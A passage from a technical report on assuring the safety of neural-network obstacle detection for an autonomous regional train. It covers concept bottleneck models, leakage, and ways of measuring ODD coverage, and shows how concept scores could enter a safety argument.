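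The study also proposes rules that a monitor could check while the vehicle is driving, for example that *g* must report exactly one main colour and exactly one shape. These rules can detect a contradictory list of concepts, and they catch a priority-road sign for which *g* recognised none of the relevant concepts. They can't detect a wrong list that is consistent. The missed roadwork sign passes because its list describes a yield sign, and the ice warning passes because "blue, round, arrow" also describes a real sign.

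### A requirement for each concept

An ordinary requirement for this system would set a minimum recall for the class "roadwork". Costa de Araujo and colleagues add one requirement for each of the sign's four concepts and attach them to the goals of their safety argument. For "triangle", the requirement is:

(roadwork images in which *g* outputs "triangle") / (all roadwork images) ≥ *θ*

The study does not set a value for the threshold *θ*. Suppose a manufacturer sets it at 0.99 for all four concepts and tests 1,000 roadwork images. *g* may then miss each concept in 10 images. If these are different images for each concept, 40 images have an incomplete list, and only 96% have a complete one. The manufacturer therefore also needs a requirement for the whole list. It needs a limit on false reports as well, because a *g* that reported every concept in every image would have perfect recall. The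 study suggests one such check, measuring how often *g* correctly reports that a roadwork sign has no number.

The four feature requirements also overlap with the class requirement. Only roadwork signs have the construction-site symbol, so recall for the symbol will be almost the same as recall for the class. Costa de Araujo and colleagues acknowledge that such correlated concepts are a weakness of their method, since the concept predictor might recognise the roadwork sign as a whole and then output all four features. As with the children and level crossings, images of unusual combinations, such as a white triangle with a blue border, would help show whether it does this.

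All 43 concepts describe the sign, and none describes weather or light, although the photographs vary in lighting and surroundings. Yet the researchers suggest a dark background, a degraded image, and shadow with partial occlusion as causes of three of the four errors they show. Requirements written with these concepts can't cover any of those conditions. If the railway manufacturer copied the approach, it could write requirements for its six objects but not for its seven light and weather entries.

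A separate recall requirement for "child" in foggy test images would be a better remedy than adding "fog" to the list that *f* receives. With "fog" on the list, *f* could learn to report fewer obstacles in fog.

### Detecting pedestrians by their body parts

Pedestrians, unlike traffic signs, have no official design, and Costa de Araujo and colleagues say concepts are much harder to define for pedestrian detection. *Inherent Interpretability for Safe Pedestrian Detection with Deep Neural Networks* (Feifel, 2025), a doctoral dissertation at the University of Oldenburg, uses the head, torso, arm and leg as concepts. An earlier version of its detector learned four typical patterns without labels, but it was hard to see what distinguished one pattern from another.

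The detector divides the image into a fine grid and computes a list of activations **z** for each position. For every body part it also learns a reference vector **c** of the same length. The squared distance between them is

*d* = Σₖ (*z*ₖ − *c*ₖ)²

A position counts as part of a head if its activation is close enough to the "head" vector. Training pulls the activations of labelled heads towards this vector and pushes those of other body parts and the background away, so an engineer doesn't have to search for a "head" direction afterwards.

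The detector is not a strict CBM because a parallel branch computes the boxes around pedestrians from the same activations. A final rule then discards any box in which the detector found no body part. This rule can remove false alarms but can't recover a pedestrian the box branch missed.

Feifel tested the method on synthetic street scenes and on real ones from the Cityscapes dataset. The table gives results for clearly visible pedestrians within 24 metres of the car. The miss rate is an average over several permitted numbers of "ghost" detections, which are boxes unrelated to any person. The last column shows the overlap (IoU) between predicted and labelled body parts.

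| Training images | Test images | Concept vectors | Miss rate | Body-part IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| synthetic | synthetic | no | 2.71% | 90.0% |
| synthetic | synthetic | yes | 2.44% | 91.0% |
| synthetic | real | no | 11.74% | 47.9% |
| synthetic | real | yes | 9.98% | 60.1% |
| synthetic, plus unlabelled real | real | yes | 3.09% | 66.7% |
| real | real | no | 0.24% | 74.9% |

The concept vectors made little difference on synthetic images, and with another feature extractor they raised the miss rate slightly, from 3.24% to 3.38%. This is still encouraging, because the traffic-sign model had lost accuracy by using concepts. The vectors also helped somewhat when the detector moved from synthetic to real images, but training on labelled real images helped far more. Even after adaptation with unlabelled real images, the detector with concept vectors had about 13 times the miss rate of the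 detector without them that was trained on labelled real images.

Feifel also measures how cleanly the body parts separate from the background in the activations, on a scale from −1 to 1. Adaptation to real images raised one version of this score from 0.87 to 0.89 and another from 0.69 to 0.83, while the miss rate fell by more than two thirds. A manufacturer who reported only the first version would have had almost no evidence that the unadapted detector was much worse.

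Body parts also need enough pixels to be detected. The dissertation leaves out pedestrians less than 50 pixels tall. For training, it shrinks the images so that a person at that limit is about 31 pixels tall, or roughly eight rows of the activation grid. The head then gets about one row, so a distant child's head or arm may not be separately detectable.

### A second opinion on each detection

A CBM can also check a detector instead of replacing it. *Interpretable Model-Agnostic Plausibility Verification for 2D Object Detectors* (Keser, Schwalbe and colleagues, 2023) describes a monitor that crops each box a detector has labelled "person" or "car" and passes the crop to a small, jointly trained CBM. If the CBM chooses a different class, the monitor raises an alarm. The CBM uses ten concepts, which are head, arm, torso, leg and hand for people, and wheel, window, headlight, door and licence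 plate for cars.

On clean test images, the concept outputs were right more than 90% of the time. When the researchers added artificial fog, snow or other disturbances of medium strength, the classification collapsed. They repaired most of the damage by placing a trainable filter in front of the CBM. The filter converts the colour image into an edge image that depends much less on the lighting. The figures show how often the CBM classified the object correctly:

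| Test images | Person, no filter | Person, with filter | Car, no filter | Car, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 89.3% | 87.4% | 91.4% | 90.3% |
| Changed brightness | 33.9% | 85.7% | 64.9% | 88.8% |
| Fog | 34.6% | 84.7% | 69.4% | 87.3% |
| Snow | 35.3% | 65.4% | 68.3% | 77.9% |

Without the filter, accuracy for people fell to between 33% and 35% under all nine disturbances, even when only the colour saturation changed. It is odd that such different changes lowered accuracy by about the same amount, and an assessor would want to know whether the altered images had something else in common. Either way, a model can have named concepts and score highly on clean images, yet still fail in conditions that an ODD lists.

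The filtered CBM initially found few errors when used as a monitor. On the COCO photographs, it flagged 4% of the "person" boxes and 12% of the "car" boxes that touched no labelled object of that class. Keser and colleagues inspected more than 50 of the boxes it had not flagged and found that most of these apparent errors came from missing or inaccurate labels. On KITTI, the road recordings used in the simulator comparison, they also counted badly placed boxes as false detections. The monitor found 1% of the false detections for pedestrians and 7% for cars. After they retrained it on labelled errors of the same detector, it found 95% for pedestrians and 56% for cars. Of its alarms, 72% were correct for pedestrians and 81% for cars.

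Because of the retraining, the monitor no longer fully meets the original aim of working with any detector. Keser and colleagues report the accuracy of the concept outputs only from before the retraining, so it is unclear whether "head" and "arm" still meant the same afterwards. The monitor checks only boxes that the detector has already produced and can't find a child whom the detector missed, so for the regional train it would mainly prevent unnecessary braking.

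### Leakage

The outputs of *g* can carry information beyond the concepts they are named after, which researchers call leakage. Suppose a CBM for the train has the concept "child" but no concept "on the track". In the training images, half of the children stand on the track and half on the platform. If *g* outputs only yes or no, *f* can't distinguish the two situations. If *g* outputs decimals, joint training may lead it to output 0.99 for a child on the track and 0.90 for one on the platform. Both values count as "child", so the concept accuracy is perfect, and *f* can give the right answer by checking whether the value is above 0.95. A safety case that explained the braking by the concept "child" would leave out the child's position, which determined whether the train braked.

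*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as the information that the decimals **ĉ** add about the label *y* once the yes-or-no values **c** are known:

leakage = *H*(*y* | **c**) − *H*(*y* | **ĉ**, **c**)

*H* is the remaining uncertainty in bits. In the images with a child, the label is as uncertain as a coin toss, so *H* is 1 bit. Once the decimal is known, *H* is 0, so the leakage is 1 bit.

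By this definition, a model that passes on only yes-or-no values can't leak, and Costa de Araujo and colleagues write that their model avoids leakage for this reason. Their claim is probably too strong, because according to *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025), leakage also happens with binary concepts, although it is weaker. If *g* wrongly predicted "snow" whenever a child stood on the track on a clear day, an *f* trained on these outputs could learn to treat "snow" as a code for danger. An engineer could look for such codes in the traffic-sign model by checking whether particular wrong concepts occur with particular signs among the 57.

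*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes several forms of leakage. A concept output may carry information about other concepts, or more information about the label than the true concept does, as in the track example. Information may also reach the label predictor through a side channel that bypasses the concepts. The box branch in Feifel's detector is close to an extreme case of this, because it predicts boxes directly from the shared activations.

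Leakage is hard to notice because it doesn't directly hurt performance, as *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out. Its test ranks the concepts by how closely they correlate with the label. An engineer trains a simple classifier to predict the label from the least correlated concept alone, then from the two least correlated, and so on, once using the outputs of *g* and once using the true concept labels. Suppose the true labels for "rain" and "dusk" predict an obstacle with 50% accuracy and the outputs of *g* for the same two concepts with 80%. Those outputs must then contain information besides rain and dusk. The leakage score averages such gaps, and a score of zero means the learned concepts never predicted the label better than the true ones.

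Each remedy has a drawback. Yes-or-no outputs leave less room for hidden information but can reduce accuracy. Training *f* independently, without the outputs of *g*, prevents it from learning a code but also leaves it unprepared for the ordinary mistakes of *g*. Other researchers have added hidden variables for the undeclared information, but Costa de Araujo and colleagues note that this makes the model harder to interpret.

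One argument for tolerating some leakage is that a label predictor restricted to the bottleneck can perform substantially worse, as *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* notes. In the track example, the train needs the leaked position to brake at the right time. For a safety case, it is better to add "on the track" to the list and test it like any other concept. This works only for information that someone has identified, and training will always reward a model with a short list for passing on more than the list covers.

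### From single signs to whole scenes

A single list of concepts can describe a cropped photograph of a sign because the photograph contains only one object. For a view along a railway line, which contains many objects, a single list does not show which property belongs to which object. The list "child, adult, track, platform" fits both a child on the track with an adult on the platform and the reverse. A concept bottleneck model for whole scenes therefore needs a separate list for each object or each position in the image.

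*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) notes that the two-part structure extends to numerical outputs and continuous concepts, so a CBM could mathematically predict bounding boxes. However, Keser and colleagues used a separate detector to find the objects first. Feifel's network detects body parts across whole street scenes but does not assemble them into people, which the dissertation leaves to future work. Neither system is a whole-scene detector whose outputs depend only on named concepts.

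The concepts would also be harder to choose. A fallen tree has the same trunk and branches as a standing one, so the list of concepts would need to include the tree's position relative to the rails. A large animal may be a cow, a deer or a horse lying down. Each of these features would need labels in the right place in thousands of images. The traffic-sign model made nearly three times as many errors as an ordinary network, even though every feature in its task was clear-cut.

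A CBM is therefore a poor choice at present for the regional train's main obstacle detector. It makes more sense as a second check on detected objects, or for reading railway signals and trackside signs, which have a small number of official colours, shapes and symbols.

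## What counts as coverage

Premise 4 of the manufacturer's argument is that adequate scores over the whole list amount to coverage. Coverage is a proportion, so a figure such as 100% means little until the manufacturer states which items it counted and what each had to do to count as covered. Engineers use the word for at least four different things, and an assessor can easily mistake one for another.

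### Four criteria under one name

The manufacturer could count the entry "child" as covered under any of these criteria:

| Kind of coverage | Criterion | How a detector can meet it and fail the other three |
|---|---|---|
| **Data** | The training images include children. | There are 50 children in a million images. The detector learned nothing from them, so the concept score is low and it misses most children. The test images are nearly identical and activate few neurons. |
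| **Neuron** | The test images activate nearly all of the network's neurons. | Varied street photographs activate every neuron. The training images contained no children, a probe can't find the concept, and the detector misses most children. |
| **Concept** | The concept score for "child" passes a threshold. | The network learned to recognise children from everyday photographs, before the manufacturer trained it on railway images without any. Its output ignores them, so it misses most of them. A small test set activates few neurons. |
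| **Performance** | The detector finds a required share of the children on the track. | A detector trained only on adults also finds children, because their outlines are similar. A probe can't tell the two apart, and the test images activate few neurons. |

A detector can meet any one of the four criteria and fail the other three. Barzamini and colleagues observed something close to the last row. Their detector found 87% of people in wheelchairs, although their sample of its training data contained no wheelchairs. Measuring a concept score or a detection rate requires images of children, but these can come from a separate test set.

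Neuron coverage is a single figure for a whole test set, so it isn't tied to any ODD entry. The manufacturer offers concept coverage as evidence, but an assessor mainly wants to know how well the model performs.

### Counting entries, pairs and cells

The figure also depends on whether the manufacturer counts single entries or combinations. These six images contain all 13 entries of the regional train's ODD:

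| Image | Object | Light | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | adult | daylight | clear |
| 2 | child | dusk | rain |
| 3 | cyclist | darkness | fog |
| 4 | car | daylight | snow |
| 5 | fallen tree | dusk | clear |
| 6 | large animal | darkness | rain |

Data coverage by entries is 13 out of 13, or 100%. But each image belongs to only one cell, so coverage by cells is 6 out of 72, or 8%. No image shows a child in darkness, in fog or in daylight.

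Counting pairs is a compromise between counting entries and counting cells. The ODD has 18 pairs of object and light (6 × 3), 24 of object and weather (6 × 4), and 12 of light and weather (3 × 4), for a total of 54. An image with one object contains three pairs, so six such images can cover at most 18 of the 54, or 33%. The six images above reach this maximum because no pair occurs twice.

The smallest set of images that covers all 54 pairs has 24, one for each pair of object and weather, with light levels chosen so that the remaining pairs also appear. For example, the child could appear at dusk in clear weather, in darkness in rain, in daylight in fog and at dusk in snow, while an adult appears in darkness and fog. The set would then contain "child and darkness", "child and fog" and "darkness and fog", but not the cell "child, darkness, fog", and 48 of the 72 cells would be empty. Darkness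 and fog both reduce contrast, so a detector could plausibly cope with either alone but fail when they occur together.

Concept scores have the same limitation, because 13 scores cover only the 13 entries. To cover the cells, the manufacturer would have to compute a separate score for each of the six objects in each of the 12 combinations of light and weather, or 72 scores in total.

### Thresholds and averages

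Suppose the manufacturer trains a probe for each entry and gets these invented accuracies on new images, where guessing would give 0.50:

| Group | Concept scores |
|---|---|
| Objects | car 0.96, adult 0.94, cyclist 0.88, large animal 0.84, child 0.81, fallen tree 0.72 |
| Light | darkness 0.98, daylight 0.97, dusk 0.79 |
| Weather | fog 0.91, clear 0.90, snow 0.86, rain 0.83 |

A high score is not necessarily desirable for fog, as the section on concepts explained, but even a manufacturer who wanted high scores throughout could report very different results:

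| Minimum score | Entries that pass | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 13 of 13 | 100% |
| 0.80 | 11 of 13 | 85% |
| 0.85 | 8 of 13 | 62% |
| 0.90 | 6 of 13 | 46% |

Someone who sees the scores before choosing the threshold can get almost any coverage figure. The manufacturer should therefore fix the threshold beforehand and give a reason for it, for example that detectors below it missed too many objects in earlier tests. With 200 test images per entry, the standard error of a score near 0.80 is also about 0.03, so "child" and "dusk" could each fall on either side of the threshold by chance.

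The manufacturer could also report one number for the whole ODD. The average score, 0.88, would pass a threshold of 0.85, but the minimum, 0.72 for "fallen tree", would fail. An average lets an excellent score for "darkness" make up for a poor one for "fallen tree", even though recognising darkness doesn't help a train avoid a tree. The minimum is the better summary for a safety case, and engineers can also use it to see which concept to work on first.

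Dividing entries differently changes the result too. If the manufacturer split "car" into car, van, bus and lorry and each scored 0.96, coverage at a threshold of 0.85 would rise from 8 of 13 to 11 of 16, or 69%, without any change to the detector. The minimum score would stay at 0.72.

But each entry's score is itself an average, so the minimum over entries can hide a weak combination. The score of 0.81 for "child" could come from 0.90 in each of the nine cells without fog and 0.54 in each of the three with fog. The probe would then barely be able to detect a child in fog, even though "child" and "fog" (0.91) both pass a threshold of 0.80.

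### Counting with a vision-language model

Counting cells requires someone to label every image. *Fighting AI with AI* (Mavridou, Gopinath and Păsăreanu, 2025) proposes having a vision-language model (VLM) do it. In SemaLens Test, the coverage module of the paper's proposed SemaLens toolkit, an engineer writes down a feature from the ODD, such as "fog", and the VLM computes how similar each image is to that text. An image covers the feature if the similarity exceeds a threshold chosen by the engineer. Statistics over the whole dataset would then show how well it covers each feature.

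The black-box version uses only the images, so it measures data coverage. The white-box version first maps the perception model's activations into the VLM's space, much as Mangal and colleagues did with their translation formula, and then measures the similarity there. This is closer to concept coverage, because an image counts only if the feature can still be recovered from the perception model's activations.

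Comparing the two versions could be more useful than either figure alone. Suppose that, of 100 images of children in fog, 90 cover "child" in the black-box version, and 55 of those also cover it in the white-box version. In the other 35, the VLM recognises a child in the image but not in the detector's activations. The detector may have failed to represent the child, or the mapping may have dropped information that the activations contain. An engineer would have to run the detector on those 35 images to find out which.

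Small VLM errors can distort the count of covered cells. Suppose an archive contains 300 images of adults in darkness and fog but none of children. If the VLM mistakes 2% of the adults for children, six images will seem to cover the missing cell. A person should therefore check the images in any cell that only a few images cover. Using a single threshold for all features is also risky, because some phrases tend to have higher similarity to images in general than others. An engineer could use a few hundred labelled images to set a separate threshold for each entry.

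Mavridou and colleagues call their work a "research idea paper" and report no coverage results. A manufacturer could try using SemaLens Test to find gaps in an image archive, but can't yet cite it as an established measure of coverage.

### Dividing the domain into bins

Expectations are stricter in aviation, where the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants test data for machine-learned components to cover the whole ODD. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) divides this into completeness, meaning that the data span the combinations in the ODD, and representativeness, meaning that they follow the distribution the ODD prescribes.

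For completeness, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, propose a procedure in five steps:

1. Combine related parameters, such as the type and intensity of precipitation, and check that this hides no difference that matters for safety.
2. Find out which parameters depend on each other, and whether the dependence follows from physics or is only statistical.
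3. Remove combinations that are impossible or harmless, and keep any whose relevance is uncertain.
4. Divide each parameter into bins, with narrower bins where a small change matters more for safety. The method calls this criticality.
5. Count the combinations of bins that contain at least one executed test. Coverage is sufficient only at 100%, and the software lists the missing combinations so that engineers can create tests for them.

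They tried it on VerticalCAS, a system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Its five variables are the difference in altitude, the vertical speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they are closest and the previous advice. Divided into bins, these give 100 × 32 × 32 × 60 × 9 = 55,296,000 combinations. They used only one bin each for the other aircraft's vertical speed and the previous advice, which left 192,000 combinations.

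Physics then removed more. An aircraft that can climb or descend at no more than 3,200 feet per minute covers at most about 53 feet per second. If the other aircraft flies level, the two can come within 100 feet of each other in *τ* seconds only if their present difference in altitude, in feet, is at most

*h*max(*τ*) = min(1500, 100 + 53.3 · *τ*)

where 1,500 feet is the limit of the ODD. Ten seconds before the closest point, for instance, this is 633 feet, so the method drops all combinations with a larger difference. It also drops encounters in which the aircraft are already moving apart vertically. This left 76,416 combinations.

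The team had 1.97 million rows of data from earlier simulations, which covered only 6,455 of the 192,000 combinations, or 3.36%. The removals eliminated more than two thirds of the covered combinations, leaving 2,001 covered out of the remaining 76,416, or 2.62%. Low coverage is unsurprising because the simulations had not been designed for it, but the result shows that the size of a dataset is a poor indicator of its coverage.

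Stefani and colleagues write that their reduction preserves all safety-relevant combinations, but this holds only under their assumptions. Most of the reduction came from giving two variables one bin each. One was the other aircraft's vertical speed, which was fixed in the simulations, so full coverage of the remaining combinations would not include encounters with a climbing aircraft. Removing combinations in which the aircraft are moving apart is also debatable, because wrong advice could turn them back towards each other.

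Engineers could use part of this method for the regional train, but it requires parameters with a numerical scale or at least an order. Light can be measured in lux and rain in millimetres per hour, but "child" and "fallen tree" have no natural order, and Stefani and colleagues leave such categories outside their scope. The engineers would have to list the objects separately and use bins for the rest. If they replaced "rain" with ISO's five rainfall grades and added four bins for distance, they would have 6 × 3 × 8 × 4 = 576 cells instead of 72. The distance bins should be narrowest near the braking distance, where a late detection matters most.

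Few of these cells are physically impossible, since every object on the list can be on the track in any weather. The operator can remove others by restricting the ODD. If the train doesn't run in darkness when it is snowing, 6 of the original 72 cells disappear. Unlike the removals in the aviation study, this one needs a rule that keeps the train in the depot in those conditions.

Engineers can also derive an ODD from recordings. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) constructs the ODD from data and gives each sample an affinity, which measures how well that ODD supports it. Regions of low affinity point to gaps in the recordings. Comparing the derived ODD with a written one would be useful to a manufacturer, because a gap can mean that a situation is rare or that nobody recorded it.

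None of these counts includes the detector's answers. Stefani and colleagues count a bin as covered once a single test falls within it, even if the model fails that test, so they call coverage "necessary but not sufficient" for safety. Their method covers only the inputs and not the model's internal representation, where different inputs may end up close together. They regard the two kinds of coverage as complementary. Concept scores could contribute to internal coverage if the manufacturer computes them per cell.

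### Weighting the cells by frequency

In *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, Wiesbrock (2026) objects to counting all cells equally, using automatic train operation as his example. He argues that a neural network will always make some mistakes, so testers can only estimate how often it makes them, and this estimate requires tests that reflect how often each situation occurs.

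He illustrates this with a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs will report an accuracy of 94%, while a tester who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs will report 86%. At the actual ratio in Germany, about three dogs to four cats, the accuracy would be 90.7%. Both test sets contain every entry on the list, and neither tester made an error.

His solution is a probabilistically extended ontology (PEON). An ontology here is a structured list of the objects in the ODD, their properties and their relations. It divides all possible situations into classes, much like the train's cells, and the PEON adds the probability of each class. Engineers could not write down thousands of these probabilities by hand, so they specify only how common each property is on its own and which properties influence each other, and an algorithm computes the rest. Testers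 can then draw random test cases from the PEON or weight existing results by the probabilities.

The weighting can be shown with invented miss rates for a child on the track:

| | Clear | Rain | Fog | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Daylight** | 1% | 2% | 6% | 3% |
| **Dusk** | 2% | 3% | 11% | 4% |
| **Darkness** | 4% | 7% | 38% | 9% |

The unweighted average miss rate across the 12 cells is 7.5%. Suppose that 70% of encounters happen in daylight, 10% at dusk and 20% in darkness, and that the weather is clear in 75%, rainy in 15%, foggy in 5% and snowy in 5%, regardless of the light. Weighting each cell's miss rate by its probability gives an average of 2.6%. If fog occurs in 10% of encounters in darkness instead of 5%, and clear weather in 70% instead of 75%, the average rises to 2.9%. A PEON is meant to capture this kind of dependence between weather and light.

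So the same test results give a miss rate of 7.5%, or about 2.6% when weighted by how often each cell occurs. The weighted figure is the best estimate of how often the train would miss a child in operation, if the probabilities are right. However, an assessor who saw only that figure would not notice the worst cell, which has a miss rate of 38% but adds less than 0.4 percentage points because it accounts for only 1% of encounters.

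Wiesbrock illustrates this problem with a system that must miss at most one person in 100 million. It misses two in 100 million people with dark skin and far fewer with light skin. If the groups are equally large, the average is about one in 100 million, so the system seems to meet the requirement. He concludes that the requirement has to hold for each group separately, and that testers should sample the remaining conditions as they occur within that group. For the train, this means a separate limit for children and probably another for children in darkness and fog.

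Wiesbrock also says that engineers should subdivide the classes until the failure rate is likely to be the same for all samples in a class. The class "child, darkness, fog" is therefore too coarse if the detector finds most children at 50 metres and hardly any at 150. He admits that nobody can do this systematically for a realistic ODD, and recommends subdividing as finely as is practical.

A manufacturer that tests every cell can use both equal counting and weighting. It can report the empty or weak cells from the unweighted results and compute the expected miss rate from the weighted ones. How many images each cell needs is a separate and expensive problem.

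### Performance in each condition

The table of miss rates also gives a figure for performance coverage. The detector meets a 5% limit in 7 of the 12 cells (58%) and a 10% limit in 10 of them (83%). The choice of limit matters as much here as the threshold did for concept scores, but an assessor can judge it more easily because a miss rate of 10% means that the detector misses one child in ten, whereas a probe accuracy of 0.80 has no such direct meaning.

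safe.trAIn, a German research project that ran from January 2022 to March 2025, worked on a regional train much like the invented one, with GoA 4 and obstacle detection by neural networks. Fraunhofer's final report, by Weiß, Drabek and colleagues, in *safe.trAIn*, presents Semantic Performance Discrepancy as a method for detecting systematic weaknesses, and ScrutinAI as a tool for visual inspection coverage. A systematic weakness is a group of images with something describable in common on which a model does worse than elsewhere. In the invented table, "fog" is one. The average miss rate over its three cells is 18%, compared with 4% over the other nine.

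Such a comparison starts from the detector's errors, so it needs labels for the conditions but no concept score. Without a label for low sun reflecting off wet rails, it would spread the resulting failures over several cells until an engineer noticed the reflection in the missed images and added the label.

The project also examined the coverage of its own metrics. Weiß and colleagues collected the partners' metrics and sorted them by whether they concerned trustworthiness, explainability or safety performance. They then checked which ones measured much the same thing, so that several similar metrics would not make an aspect look well covered. At the start of the project, very few metrics addressed explainability. A manufacturer could check its concept scores for the same kind of redundancy. For example, probe accuracy and mask overlap for "child" are hardly independent evidence if both come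 from the same layer and the same images.

### Why neuron coverage lost support

Attempts to judge a network from its internal activations predate concept scores. In ordinary software testing, code coverage is the share of a program's instructions that the tests execute, and any instruction they miss may contain an unnoticed error. In 2017, the testing tool DeepXplore introduced an equivalent for neural networks called neuron coverage, which is the share of neurons that at least one test input activates above a threshold.

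Other researchers proposed refinements. One refinement divides each neuron's range of values into sections and counts the sections that the tests reach. Another counts how many neurons are among the most active in their layer for at least one input. All of these measures rest on the assumption that a network with better coverage will be more reliable.

In *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) tested this assumption on 100 image classifiers. They trained 25 networks and attacked each with three methods that make small changes to images to cause errors. They then retrained each network separately on the altered images from each attack, which gave 75 more. They compared eight coverage measures with two measures of robustness, meaning resistance to such changes.

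The comparison used Kendall's *τ*, which is based on whether two measures put each pair of networks in the same order. It is 1 if they always agree, −1 if they always disagree and about 0 if they are unrelated. *τ* ranged from −0.16 to −0.29 for neuron coverage and the CLEVER score, one of the robustness measures, so networks with higher neuron coverage were, if anything, slightly less robust. Neuron coverage did not correlate significantly with the other robustness measure.

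This comparison used the same test images for all networks, although engineers mostly use coverage to compare test sets for one network. Closer to that use, the study also examined whether networks improved more when the added images had raised coverage more, and found no positive correlation for any coverage measure. Dong and colleagues suggest that the measures may be too weak, because a few images can already reach high neuron coverage. Their networks classified only handwritten digits and tiny colour photographs, and the study tested resistance to deliberate attacks rather than abilities such as detecting a child in fog. Coverage may therefore still help with other kinds of failure, but the study removed the main reason for assuming that it does.

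Neural Coverage (NLC), a 2023 attempt to repair neuron coverage, measures how widely the neurons' values vary and how they vary together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, found that NLC lacks basic properties of a coverage measure. For example, if two tests give a neuron the values 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with the values 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, so more testing has reduced the coverage.

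To avoid this, NLC counts a new test only if it raises the value, but that makes the result depend on the order of the tests. If the tests with 5 and −5 come first, all four count and the result is 62.5, but if those two come last, they don't count and the result is 100. In experiments with real networks, shuffling the test images changed NLC by up to 10.42%. More than 89% of the value came from the last layer, although NLC is supposed to represent all layers. NLC also has no upper limit, so a tester can't use it to decide when to stop.

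The review concerns only this measure, and Kim and colleagues note that simple neuron coverage doesn't have these defects. They object more generally that coverage differs from the ability to reveal faults, since a test set made only of difficult cases may reveal many faults but have low coverage. They also cite earlier studies in which higher coverage wasn't always associated with better models, and one in which raising neuron coverage produced less natural images and could coincide with finding fewer faults.

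Railway engineers reached a similar view in KI-LOK, a German project that developed test methods for neural networks in trains from 2021 to 2024. According to the project summary *KI-LOK*, the partners considered measuring neuron coverage and using formal methods, but both "turned out not to be effective". They chose to divide the ODD into classes and test those, which led to the PEON. The summary agrees with the published studies, but it is weak evidence by itself because it gives no measurements to support this conclusion and describes the work of ITPower Solutions, which helped develop the alternative.

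Leuschel, Gruteser and Roßbach (2024), in *Prüfverfahren für KI-basierte Komponenten im Eisenbahnbetrieb*, describe the formal methods work at the University of Düsseldorf, another partner in the project. They concluded that nobody can describe the correctness of obstacle detection mathematically, so they built a formal model of the system around the network, including the decision to brake, and left the network itself to tests and robustness checks.

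One clear advantage of concept coverage over neuron coverage is that an assessor can understand what a missing concept might mean, because a concept such as "child" is an entry in the ODD, unlike an individual neuron. But concept scores still need to be compared with how the networks behave, since neuron coverage also seemed reasonable until researchers made that comparison.

### Testing whether the scores predict misses

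A manufacturer could make that comparison with its own detector. These are the invented scores for the six objects again, with invented miss rates:

| | Car | Adult | Cyclist | Large animal | Child | Fallen tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Concept score** | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| **Miss rate** | 1% | 2% | 4% | 9% | 3% | 6% |

If the scores predict performance, an object with a higher score should have a lower miss rate. Six objects form 15 pairs, and in 12 of them the object with the higher score does have the lower miss rate. The three exceptions are cyclist and child, large animal and child, and large animal and fallen tree. Kendall's *τ* is therefore (12 − 3)/15 = 0.6. But chance alone would produce a value at least this high about 7% of the time, because 49 of the 720 possible orders of six objects agree with the scores at least this well.

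The 72 cells would allow a stronger test and would also show how the scores can be used. In the earlier example, the probe for "child" scored 0.90 in every cell without fog and 0.54 in every cell with fog, where the detector's miss rates were 6%, 11% and 38%. The low score would have directed an engineer to the cells with fog, but it would not have distinguished the 6% miss rate from the 38% one, which is the most likely to lead to a child's death.

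The manufacturer should also repeat the comparison for successive versions of the detector, because a score that ranks the cells correctly may still barely change when the detector improves. For example, one version of Feifel's separation score barely rose when his pedestrian detector became much better.

If the scores passed these tests, the manufacturer could use them to decide which cells to test first, or to flag cells with few images. They could hardly replace the detection tests, because the manufacturer has to measure misses to establish that a score predicts them. A relationship found in cells with many images may also fail in cells with few, where the manufacturer would most like to rely on it.

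## How concept scores enter a safety argument

Premise 5 of the manufacturer's argument is the step from coverage to the claim that the regional train is acceptably safe in its ODD. The manufacturer has to write this step out in the safety case so that an assessor can see which claim each concept score supports and what else that claim depends on.

### A notation for safety arguments

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) represents the argument as a tree. The top node is a goal, which is a claim such as "the train is acceptably safe in its ODD". A strategy explains how the engineer divides a goal into smaller ones, such as by hazard or by type of obstacle. Each branch ends in evidence, such as a test report. Engineers can also attach context (for example, the ODD definition), assumptions and justifications.

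A tree can look complete even though one of its links is weak. If the goal is "the detector finds children in darkness" and the test report comes from brightly lit stations, the tree has evidence under the goal, but that evidence doesn't support it. As a remedy, Schwalbe describes assurance claim points, which mark where the engineer has to argue separately that the evidence supports the goal or that an assumed context holds. Concept scores often fit better at such a point than at the end of a branch, because they can show whether a good test result came about for the right reason.

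Thomas and Conrad (2025), in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, note that most arguments about such systems are uncertain to some degree, and refer to Burton and Herd (2023) for ways of managing the uncertainty. Burton and Herd's top-level argument for machine learning has five parts: specification, data, design, performance and operation. Applied to the regional train, concept scores could contribute to them as follows:

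| Part | What the manufacturer has to show | What a concept score could add |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The requirements for the detector match what the train needs. | Nothing, because the score already presupposes a definition of "child". |
| Data | The images represent the ODD. | A hint that images are missing, if a search of the network finds no trace of an entry. |
| Design | The network and its training suit the task. | Evidence that the network encodes "child" and that its output depends on it. |
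| Performance | The detector finds enough children in each cell. | A reason to test some cells more thoroughly. |
| Operation | The train copes with errors and changes after approval. | A monitor, such as one that looks for eyes where the detector reports nothing. |

The contribution is most direct under "design". Under "performance", the evidence has to be a count of detected and missed children.

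### Schwalbe's template

Schwalbe's template is organised by the ways a neural network can fail. She distinguishes them by how a test set would have to differ from a reference set, usually the training data, for the network to fail more often.

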